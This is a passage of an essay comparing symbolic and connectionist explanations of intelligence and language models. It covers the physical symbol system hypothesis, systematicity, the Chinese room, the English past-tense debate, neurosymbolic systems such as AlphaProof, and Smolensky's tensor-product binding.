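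Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The same objection applies to the name "PARROT", which assumes that the program doesn't understand.

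## The case that intelligence needs symbols

Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that every system with general intelligence, human or machine, works by building and transforming structures made of symbols. If they were right, explaining intelligent behaviour means finding those structures and the processes that act on them. A description of a language model in terms of probabilities would then leave out what is needed to explain any intelligent behaviour it shows.

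### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Their definition starts with symbols, which are physical patterns such as marks on paper or charges in a memory chip. Symbols combine into larger structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Expressions must also connect to something beyond themselves. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates one of the system's own processes and the system can carry out that process. On an ordinary computer, a file name designates a file, and a program is an expression that the machine interprets.

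The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of human scope that serves the system's ends and adapts to the demands of real situations.

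Newell and Simon insisted that the claim was empirical and could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, under which doctors know what kind of cause to look for but may not always find it. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they cited twenty years of programs, including chess programs that had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence that symbol systems are necessary came from psychology. Researchers had subjects think aloud while solving problems, then worked out which symbolic steps the subjects seemed to be taking. Many of those steps went into the General Problem Solver, a program meant to work on problems of any kind.

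Newell and Simon also argued that nobody had a rival theory specific enough to test as a program. That was a fair criticism of psychology in 1976, but a language model is now such a rival. They claimed that an intelligent machine is itself organised as a symbol system. Language models, like weather simulations, run on digital computers, which are close relatives of physical symbol systems. That doesn't save the hypothesis, because the hardware doesn't settle how the model itself is organised.

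### What a written rule explains

The appeal of the symbolic view is easiest to see in a small example. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write common sense down as facts and rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) mentions three of the things it tried to capture: every daughter is somebody's child, parents love their children, and the sight of a loved one brings a smile. With variables in place of people, they become:

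- Rule 1: if x is a daughter of y, then x is a child of y.
- Rule 2: if x is a child of y, then y loves x.
- Rule 3: if y loves x and y sees x, then y smiles.

The program now receives the facts that Bea is a daughter of Ann and that Ann sees Bea. Rule 1, with Bea for x and Ann for y, yields "Bea is a child of Ann". Rule 2 turns this into "Ann loves Bea". Rule 3 combines that with the second fact to yield "Ann smiles".

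Those steps fully explain why the program reached this conclusion. They also show that without rule 2, or without the fact that Ann sees Bea, the program would not have concluded that Ann smiles. If the real Ann does not smile, at least one rule or fact is wrong, and an engineer can check each one to find the error. The explanation "It produced a probable continuation" does not show why a system reached a conclusion, what would have changed it, or where an error came from.

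The derivation still works if someone follows McDermott's advice about names and replaces "loves" with "G0034" throughout, because the rules depend only on which symbols match.

### Jerry, Paul and the parts of a thought

In the 1980s many psychologists turned to connectionism, which explains behaviour in terms of networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) with what is still the best-known argument that minds need symbols.

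The case begins with the observation that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" (Millière and Buckner's version of the example) also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Where is the station?" without being able to say anything else, but native speakers never know their own language in this way.

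Grammar explains why a speaker who can form one sentence can also form others like it. Suppose a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, that "Jerry" and "Paul" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a verb. The rule then allows four sentences, including "Jerry loves Jerry", and a speaker who has mastered it can form all four. The speaker can also work out what they mean, because language is largely compositional: the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are combined. "Paul", for example, refers to the same person in each sentence where it appears.

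Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the argument from sentences to thoughts. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. They concluded that the two thoughts must involve mental representations (internal states that the mind uses because they carry information about something) built from the same parts. They expected the same of animals, and thought it would be very odd to find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

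Fodor and Pylyshyn required that mental representations have parts and that the mind's processes respond to those parts. A symbol system can apply the rule that derives P from "P and Q" to any expression of that form, however complicated P may be. They compared this with a toy network in which one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first triggers activity in the second. The network draws the right inference, but the node for "A and B" doesn't contain the node for "A". The labels only help the reader, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped them. A mind built this way could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

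They argued that spreading each representation over many units does not help, because the parts of a pattern need not stand for anything. Having one feature for Jerry as the lover and another for Jerry as the beloved does not help either. If each feature is a basic unit, these two have no more in common with each other than either has with the feature "has a handle".

This led to a dilemma. A network without structured symbols fails to explain systematicity, while a network with them merely implements a symbol system, as the switches in a chip implement a word processor. The second kind of network would be interesting as hardware, but the explanation of thought would still be symbolic.

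In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that connectionists had never renounced structured representations and had made numerous attempts to build them into networks. Paul Smolensky gave the most developed answer of this kind. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could put "Jerry" in a class of words that can only come before the verb, and "Paul" in a class that can only come after it. A machine with that grammar would still be a symbol system, but it would produce "Jerry loves Paul" and never "Paul loves Jerry".

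I think Aizawa's objection seriously weakens the argument from systematicity. A grammar with a single class of noun phrases explains systematicity, but something has to explain why people have that grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase, but the idea of a symbol system does not by itself predict this fact about how children learn.

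Today's language models have also weakened the claim that networks fail. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that these models rarely show the piecemeal abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of networks. Even for GPT-2, a small model by current standards, about 67 percent of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure not found in any sentence of its training data. But small changes in spelling or capitalisation can alter what a model does, which should not happen if it applies a rule to the structure of the request.

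Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbolic systems describe the problems that people and networks solve, while networks describe how both arrive at approximate solutions. This view avoids the dilemma, because a network that is systematic almost all the time has neither failed outright nor implemented a symbol system exactly. It also fits the evidence that people are not perfectly systematic either. However, the networks' systematic behaviour is weaker evidence about network design than it looks, because the models learned from text and code that people produced using grammars and programming languages.

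### A rule that applies to anything

A rule with a variable, such as "the output is the same as x", applies to every x, including ones the learner has never met. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the case for symbols by arguing that the standard networks of the time did not learn such rules from examples, even when they fitted every example perfectly.

In his best-known demonstration, a network is trained to copy a four-digit binary number, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The training examples, such as 0010 and 1010, are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When the network is then given 1111, it tends to answer 1110, while people who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111.

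The reason lies in how training changes the weights. The change in a connection's weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input activity

The last input digit was 0 in every example, so the connections leading from it never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, so the last output unit learned to produce 0 whatever the input. The network could not apply what it had learned about copying the first three digits to the last, because each output unit had its own weights.

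Marcus and his colleagues also had evidence that people pick up such rules very early. In a 1999 experiment, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to invented three-syllable sequences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard sequences made of new syllables. Most infants paid more attention to the sequences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", which suggests they had learned something like "the third syllable is the same as the first". Connectionists answered with networks that reproduced the result. During the same period, the two sides were also in a longer dispute over how children learn the past tense of English verbs.

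Marcus's argument from variables identifies a real limit on learning from examples, but where that limit falls depends on how the network encodes its inputs and which weights it shares. A network that used the same weights for every digit could copy the fourth digit as easily as the first. The transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it avoids this particular failure. It still faces a version of the problem with a token that never occurred in training, because training never adjusted that token's embedding to fit its use.

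### The same words as a put-down

So far, "symbol manipulator" has been a compliment, but many people use it as a criticism, meaning that a machine only shuffles marks without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made the most famous argument for this criticism in 1980.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the book, which identifies the characters only by their shape, tells him which ones to pass back. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, and that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

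The usual reply is that Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because his critics can say that the memorised rules would form a second mind that the English-speaking Searle can't access. I don't see how the thought experiment could refute them, since it relies on the man's own report of what he understands.

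Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. The learner would go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching a meaning. Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, and Bender and Koller's octopus certainly is. Harnad proposed that some basic symbols get their meaning from a learned ability to recognise things through the senses, and that other symbols be defined in terms of those. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". He suggested using neural networks for the recognition, which made his proposal a hybrid of neural networks and symbols.

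"Symbol manipulator" is used in two different senses. For Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn, it expresses a hypothesis about mechanism: a system has internal structures with parts, and its processes respond to how those parts fit together. As a put-down, it means that the symbols stand for nothing to the system itself. The Chinese room argument is about meaning. It starts from the assumption that the machine's answers are perfect, so it is no objection to a hypothesis about intelligent action. It also applies to machines that have no symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because the man in the room could, with enough paper and time, do a neural network's multiplications by hand and still not understand Chinese.

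Newell and Simon drew part of this distinction themselves. They wrote that formal logic had been a game played with "meaningless tokens", and that progress had begun by ignoring meaning altogether. In their account, the modern idea of a symbol arrived only in 1956 with list processing, a way of programming in which one item in memory can hold the address of another and so give access to it. Designation in their sense is a weak requirement, which an AI agent meets when it deletes a file by writing its name in a command. Searle wanted more than designation, something he thought brains have and programs lack.

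People who call a language model a "mere symbol manipulator" are usually making a claim about meaning. If they were describing its mechanism, they would be crediting the model with exactly what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lack.

### Writing the rules by hand

The strongest evidence against the symbolic programme is its own record. Expert systems, the commercial hope of symbolic AI in the 1980s, encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Some worked well within their field. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In one evaluation, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's own doctors. But MYCIN had no rules for anything else, and every extension required more of an expert's time.

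Cyc was an attempt to remove that limit by writing down everything the experts took for granted. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to an article in Scientific American. Its trouble with exceptions is visible in the derivation about Ann. Some people do not love their children, and seeing someone you love does not always make you smile. A programmer can add "unless they are estranged" to rule 2, but estranged parents sometimes love their children too. In the same article, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

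Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized from such cases in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, until general methods that use more computing power overtake it. His examples included speech recognition, where IBM's success with word counts fits this pattern well, and chess, where Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Sutton concluded that researchers should build on search and learning, because both keep improving as computers get faster.

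Sutton's lesson is a good argument against writing knowledge in by hand, but a much weaker one against symbols. Deep Blue's search worked on explicit positions and legal moves, and Newell and Simon had spent the second half of their lecture arguing that symbol systems solve problems by search. They also thought such a system needs rules of thumb to keep the search small, and Sutton's history counts against that view. But Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, still combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

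Sutton told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He pairs "symbolic" with "manually crafted", but a system might also learn its symbols. Jiayuan Mao, who works on robots and hopes for systems that do this, has evidence that symbols can at least reduce the amount of data needed. Her system uses a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says that a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on this task, while hers needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92 percent with 7,000. The reduction is large, but the task suits symbols unusually well because its objects have clear edges and the relations between them are either true or false.

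### Networks that call symbolic programs

A newer argument for the symbolic view is that its rivals have adopted symbolic methods without acknowledging it. For example, a chatbot may answer an arithmetic question by having its neural network write a short Python program, which the Python interpreter then executes by fixed rules. People who favour such combinations call them neurosymbolic.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is a clear example. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. Suppose the goal is to prove that a statement holds for every whole number n. The neural network might propose induction. Lean then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, proving the statement for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. If a proposed step is invalid, Lean rejects it. The system searches through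 many sequences of steps until no goals are left. During training, DeepMind trained the network on each proof that Lean accepted, so that it proposed better steps next time.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have.

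Marcus welcomed the result in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). A year later, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, his essay on models from OpenAI and xAI, argued that companies that had long dismissed neurosymbolic AI were now relying on it. By April 2026 he was claiming victory in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, where he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and said it succeeded because it was neurosymbolic. His evidence was a file in leaked source code, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, which he took to be classical symbolic AI.

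The file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional software, as most commercial products do, but not how much of the agent's success comes from that software. The claim that it's better because it is neurosymbolic is a guess until someone runs the same model inside a much simpler loop, and an older model inside Anthropic's loop, and compares the results.

Critics also deny that tools change what the network is. In the Hacker News discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called Marcus's essay a surrender because a model that runs Python is still a neural network. Using a calculator doesn't make an accountant's brain a calculator. The commenter is right that the network is unchanged, but Marcus is right about the product that combines it with symbolic tools. Mitchell rightly drew a similar distinction between a chatbot and the language model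 inside it. Neither point establishes Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which says that symbols are necessary for intelligence.

The results of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad count against the view that AI needs symbolic tools to solve hard mathematical problems. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, reaching the gold-medal standard, and they worked in ordinary mathematical prose without a proof checker. Checkers may still have helped to train them. Checkers also remain valuable because a mathematician can trust a proof that Lean accepts without trusting the network that found it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus point to persistent difficulties in getting large models to reason reliably with symbols. Reliability is the strongest argument for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic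 methods.

The symbolic part of a hybrid also explains only some of what the system does. AlphaProof's finished proof explains why the theorem is true as completely as the three rules explained why Ann smiles, but it does not explain why the network proposed induction at the first step rather than one of the many other moves Lean would have accepted. Similarly, a chatbot's Python program does not explain why the network chose what each variable stands for and how the steps depend on one another. The network makes those choices before the interpreter runs the program.

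## The connectionist case: explaining behaviour by learned representations

When AlphaProof's network proposes induction, connectionists look for the explanation in the patterns of activity inside the network and the learning that shaped them, since no written rule explains the proposal. They rely on distributed representations, in which each word or idea corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Their central claim is that such a network can behave as though it followed a rule, even though nobody programmed that rule and no part of the network stores it.

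The longest dispute over this claim concerned the past tense of English verbs. Most verbs add -ed, which speakers pronounce in one of three ways depending on the sound before it ("sacked", "sagged", "patted"). A small minority are irregular, such as "go" and "sing". Many children first say "came", then "comed" for a while, then "came" again. Children also add the regular ending to invented verbs, so they cannot have memorised every form they use. The obvious explanation is that they have learned a rule and sometimes apply it too widely.

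### A past tense without a rule

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) argued that lawful behaviour can come from a mechanism in which "there is no explicit representation of the rule". They built a small network to show how. They agreed that rules are a useful way to describe what people say. Many linguists, however, held that speakers store the rules of grammar as explicit statements, and cannot report them only because a specialised part of the mind keeps them out of reach.

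The network needed a fixed number of inputs, but verbs vary in length. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, explain that each word was therefore split into overlapping groups of three sounds. For example, "cat" became #ka, kat and at#, with # marking the edges of the word. The network then replaced the sounds in each group with features such as "vowel" or "unvoiced", so similar-sounding words shared some inputs. It had 460 input units for these features, 460 output units for the features of the past tense, and a connection from every input to every output. Everything the network learned about verbs was stored in these 211,600 connections.

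Whenever an output unit was wrong, training adjusted the weights from its active inputs. Rumelhart and McClelland started with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and later added 410 more, most of them regular. The network got the first verbs right, began to regularise some of the irregular ones after the new verbs were added, and then gradually recovered, much as children do.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one output unit marks an added -ed and switches on when its total input is above zero. Early in training, the features of "come" contribute −1, so the unit stays off and the network produces "came". Training on hundreds of regular verbs then raises the weights from features that "come" shares with verbs such as "hum". If this adds 2, the total rises to +1 and the network produces "comed". More training on "come" lowers the weights from features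 that few other verbs have. If this subtracts 2, the total falls back to −1 and the network produces "came" again.

The same weights and learning procedure produce the correct "hummed", the mistaken "comed" and the recovery from that mistake. The network has no separate rule for regular verbs and no list of exceptions.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a rebuttal of more than a hundred pages in 1988. They estimated that the network favoured the correct past tense for only about 67 percent of verb stems. Many of its errors were unlike children's. It blended regular and irregular forms, as in "ated", which children rarely do unless they have mistaken "ate" for a present tense. It also treated regular verbs as irregular, turning "ping" into "pang", whereas children mostly make the opposite error.

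They traced other failures to the coding. The words "slit" and "silt" contain the same sounds but share no group of three sounds, so the coding treats them as unrelated. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but the two words produce the same set of groups, so the network could not have told them apart however long it trained. It also could not distinguish "write" from "right", which sound identical but have the past tenses "wrote" and "righted".

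Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection concerned the network's childlike sequence of errors. The network began to produce forms like "comed" when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added a large number of regular verbs to its training. They justified this by saying that young children know mostly irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that irregular verbs do not dominate children's early vocabulary, and that the proportion of regular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant while they are learning. If so, the network's errors matched children's because of the training schedule.

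They also pointed out that the network could easily learn to reverse the sounds of every word, turning "brag" into "garb". No human language forms a tense this way. A theory of language learning should explain why people learn some patterns and never others, and a network that can learn either kind does not explain this.

In Pinker and Prince's theory, people apply a rule to regular verbs and retrieve irregular ones from memory, where similar verbs can influence each other. Replying to questions from Stevan Harnad, they said they had never claimed that connectionist networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. They wanted to know which theory of human psychology was true, and only evidence about what people learn, and how, could answer that.

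### What better networks repaired

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder–decoder network, a design developed for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces the past tense the same way, so it preserves the order of the sounds and can handle words of any length. "Slit" and "silt" now have the same learned representations of individual sounds, in a different order.

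They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a tenth for a final test. The network learned 99.8 percent of the training verbs. On the test verbs, it was right for 98.9 percent of the regular ones and 28.6 percent of the irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is less of a failure than it looks, because someone who has never met "throw" cannot know that its past tense is "threw". The network's errors on irregular verbs were all regular forms like "throwed", and it produced no blends like "ated". It also produced "slung" for "sling", apparently by analogy with "fling" and "cling".

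This answers the objection that networks cannot learn the past tense well, though the 67 percent and the later figures come from different sets of verbs. The match with children improved only partly. Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data constant, and their network went back and forth between forms of individual verbs before settling. For "cling", it produced "clinged", then "clung", then "clinged" again. Some researchers have reported similar wavering in children. But the network did not go through a general period of regularising irregular verbs, and Kirov and Cotterell left open which unnatural patterns would be hard for such a network to learn.

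They also compared the network with people on invented verbs. In an earlier experiment, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked adults for the past tense of verbs such as "rife" and counted how many said "rifed" and how many said "rofe". The network's probabilities followed these counts slightly better than the scores from Albright and Hayes's own rule-based program did, with a rank correlation of 0.48 against 0.35 for regular forms and 0.45 against 0.36 for irregular ones. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the forms in the same order.)

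That result did not hold up well. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies of the network that differed mainly in their random starting weights. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with human data ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had reported a single network, whose scores were near the top of those ranges. Corkery and colleagues also pooled 50 networks, treating each as one participant, because each might resemble a single speaker. The old rule-based program still fitted the human data best on six of eight measures.

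Stopping the training early made the networks' answers on invented verbs more like people's, but the networks then got only 6.5 percent of the real irregular verbs right. Adults handle both kinds of verb well, so neither the partly trained nor the fully trained network is a satisfactory model of an adult speaker.

Corkery and colleagues also examined the internal patterns of one of the networks. Nobody had labelled the voiced speech sounds for it, but the patterns fell into three groups that matched the three pronunciations of -ed almost exactly. Rumelhart and McClelland had supplied such features by hand, whereas this network learned them because they helped it predict endings. Connectionists want to explain behaviour by learned representations of this kind. However, the grouping alone does not show that the network uses it. Showing that would require intervening on the patterns.

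Albright and Hayes's program also makes the two theories harder to distinguish. McClelland and Patterson described the symbolic rule as one that people acquire suddenly and apply to every verb stem regardless of its sound or meaning. They reported that people acquire the regular past tense gradually and that both sound and meaning affect how they use it, as the connectionist account predicts. Such graded behaviour counts against a single all-purpose rule, but it is weak evidence that a system has no rules. Albright and Hayes's program has many explicit rules of different breadth, each with a confidence score, so it also predicts that some regular forms will sound better than others.

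Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote 25 years later that it was unclear who had won, though research on language had meanwhile turned towards its statistical structure.

### By rule or by analogy

Researchers can compare a language model's behaviour with the text it learned from, which they can never fully do for a child. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* for English nouns formed by adding -ness or -ity to adjectives. They studied GPT-J, one of the few large models whose training text is public.

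Adjectives in -ish always take -ness in that text ("selfishness"), and those in -able usually take -ity ("availability"). A rule and an analogy with similar words make the same prediction for these adjectives, so a model's success on them is not evidence for either. Adjectives in -ive and -ous are more useful because some take -ity ("sensitivity") and others take -ness ("manipulativeness").

Hofmann and colleagues made up 50 adjectives for each of the four endings. They trained two simpler programs on the relevant words from GPT-J's training text and checked how often each program's choice of ending matched GPT-J's. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, and the other was an analogy program that stores examples and picks the ending whose examples are most similar to the new word. Each program had one version that counted every distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence.

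| Invented adjectives ending in | Best match by rules | Best match by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The invented word "pepulative" shows how the programs differ. The rule learner applies a rule that adds -ity after -tive. But a close neighbour, "manipulativeness", occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy program that counts every occurrence therefore chooses -ness, and so does GPT-J.

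The table supports analogy less clearly than the paper's title suggests. For -ive, the gap between the best versions of the two programs is not statistically significant. Because there are only two endings to choose from, a match of about 70 percent also leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained.

Hofmann and colleagues' other test is more persuasive. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule instead of storing them, its confidence should be the same for rare and common nouns. They measured confidence as the extra probability it gave to the form that occurred in its training text over the one that did not. For every ending, even the most regular, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about those that occurred ten times or fewer. The difference was largest where -ness and -ity competed most.

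They conclude that no rule handles any of the endings. The result rules out a system that applies a rule to regular words without remembering anything about them individually. It does not rule out one that has learned a general rule and also remembers common words, since memory would raise its confidence in those words. Still, analogy predicts the smooth change from very regular endings to variable ones, whereas a theory with a separate rule component needs something more to explain it.

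The findings give less support to using language models as models of people. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers about the same invented adjectives. The analogy program that counts each distinct word once matched the speakers' majority choice for 76 percent of the -ive words and 64 percent of the -ous words. GPT-J matched it for 63 and 50 percent, and GPT-4 for only 44 and 40 percent. People seem to generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while these models depend more on how often particular words occur. Neither model is current, but GPT-4 matched people less often than GPT-J despite being much more capable.

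### Rules as approximations

Paul Smolensky had proposed in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that symbolic rules approximate a finer description of what a network does. He compared the two descriptions to Newton's mechanics and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a ball extremely well, but the exact account is at a lower level, and it explains both why Newton's laws work and where they fail. Similarly, Smolensky argued, the exact laws of intuitive thought concern the activity of many small units, most of which stand for nothing that has a name. (He accepted that people sometimes do follow explicit rules, as when a beginner works through written instructions.)

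One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance increases. No part of it contained Ohm's law. Its units influenced one another through many weak constraints, and its answer was the state they settled into. Given a consistent problem and enough time, it answered as though it had applied the laws of circuits. If the information was contradictory or time was too short, it still produced an answer that satisfied most of the constraints. A program that strictly applied the laws would have derived a contradiction or run out of time before reaching an answer.

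On this view, the rule "add -ness after -ish" approximates GPT-J's behaviour, as Newton's laws approximate the motion of a ball. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because it makes accurate predictions where Newton's laws fail, and a finer description of GPT-J should meet the same standard. Analogy with stored words has a modest success of this kind, since it predicts the frequency effect in GPT-J and a simple rule does not.

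### Jerry and Paul in four numbers

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network either lacks structured representations or merely implements a symbol system. Smolensky answered with a way of putting structure into patterns of activity. Simply adding patterns together does not preserve that structure. If Jerry is the pattern (1, 0) and Paul is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) for both "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", so it doesn't show who loves whom.

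Smolensky's solution, tensor-product binding, also gives each role a pattern. Let the agent, who does the loving, be (1, 0), and let the patient, who is loved, be (0, 1). To bind a name to a role, multiply every number in the name by every number in the role. This is the outer product, written ⊗, and here it gives a square of four numbers. With a semicolon between the rows, the two sentences become:

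Jerry loves Paul: Jerry ⊗ agent + Paul ⊗ patient = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

Paul loves Jerry: Paul ⊗ agent + Jerry ⊗ patient = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The sums now differ. We can find the agent by multiplying each row by the agent's pattern, entry by entry, and adding up the products in each row. For the first sentence this gives (1×1 + 0×0, 0×1 + 1×0) = (1, 0), which is the pattern for Jerry. For the second it gives (0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), which is the pattern for Paul. Multiplying by the patient's pattern, (0, 1), recovers the patient in the same way.

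With these patterns, each of the four numbers stands for one person in one role. If the agent is instead (0.6, 0.8) and the patient is (0.8, −0.6), "Jerry loves Paul" becomes [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6] and "Paul loves Jerry" becomes [0.8 −0.6; 0.6 0.8]. No number now belongs to one role alone, but multiplying either matrix by the agent's pattern still gives exactly (1, 0) for the first sentence and (0, 1) for the second.

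Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a representation do not exist and so cannot cause anything. When someone writes "Jerry loves Paul", the word "Jerry" is on the page and a machine can respond to it, but in Smolensky's scheme only the sums exist. This objection is too strict, because a network can do the multiplication and its next step can depend on the result. The other half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is harder to avoid. If recovery is always exact, the network looks like an unusual way of building a symbol system.

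Smolensky's best answer is that recovery need not be exact. Suppose the patterns for the roles overlap, with the agent at (1, 0) and the patient at (0.6, 0.8). "Jerry loves Paul" is then [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and multiplying by the agent's pattern gives (1, 0.6), which is mostly Jerry with some Paul. A network like this would usually get the agent right but sometimes confuse it with the patient, most often when the roles are similar. The symbolic description would be a good approximation, and we could predict the errors from the patterns. The scheme shows that networks can represent structure this way. But Smolensky designed it by hand, so it doesn't show that training leads them to do so.

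### Networks trained on the work of symbol users

Psychologists once took people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples as evidence that the mind uses symbols. Griffiths and colleagues update the connectionist case by pointing out that neural networks now show all three to a considerable degree, so these abilities no longer favour symbolic accounts of the mind.

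Learning from a few examples was the hardest of the three for earlier networks. One remedy is meta-learning, which trains a network on thousands of small learning problems instead of one large one. Each problem might include invented words, a few examples of what they mean, and some new combinations to interpret. With training, the network gets better at working out the meanings of new words from a handful of examples. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained this way capture the variety of people's answers, including their mistakes, better than purely symbolic models do.

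Griffiths and colleagues caution that a better network design was not enough by itself, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still often failed to generalise systematically. Large language models learn from trillions of words, while people need roughly 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that smaller amount are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols as a description of the problem being solved, which the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, because the models learned from the text and code of symbol users. They also allow that closer study might show that some networks implement symbol systems.

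Prince and Pinker (1988) had already pressed that last point in defence of symbols, in a letter to an AI mailing list. They argued that connectionists can defend either a specific kind of network or networks in general, but not both. In their view, a specific kind makes interesting predictions but explains only some things, while networks in general can learn almost anything and so "explain nothing without an appeal to the rules" that they happen to implement.

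The objection has become stronger as networks have become more capable. A transformer can learn English, Python or an invented language with the same design and training procedure, so "a network learned it" does not explain why a transformer trained on English forms the past tense with -ed. The explanation has to describe the pattern in English verbs, and a rule is usually the shortest description. The rule also explains why a child, Kirov and Cotterell's network and a modern chatbot, which have little in common internally, all add -ed to new verbs.

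But the rule does not explain a particular system's exceptions to it. GPT-J's training text contains no noun ending in -ishity, and a rule that adds -ness after -ish would never produce one. Yet with one of the twelve prompts that Hofmann and colleagues tried, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity". To explain those two words, we have to look at what GPT-J learned about other words and how the prompt affected its use of them.

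## The case that "next-token predictor" understates these systems

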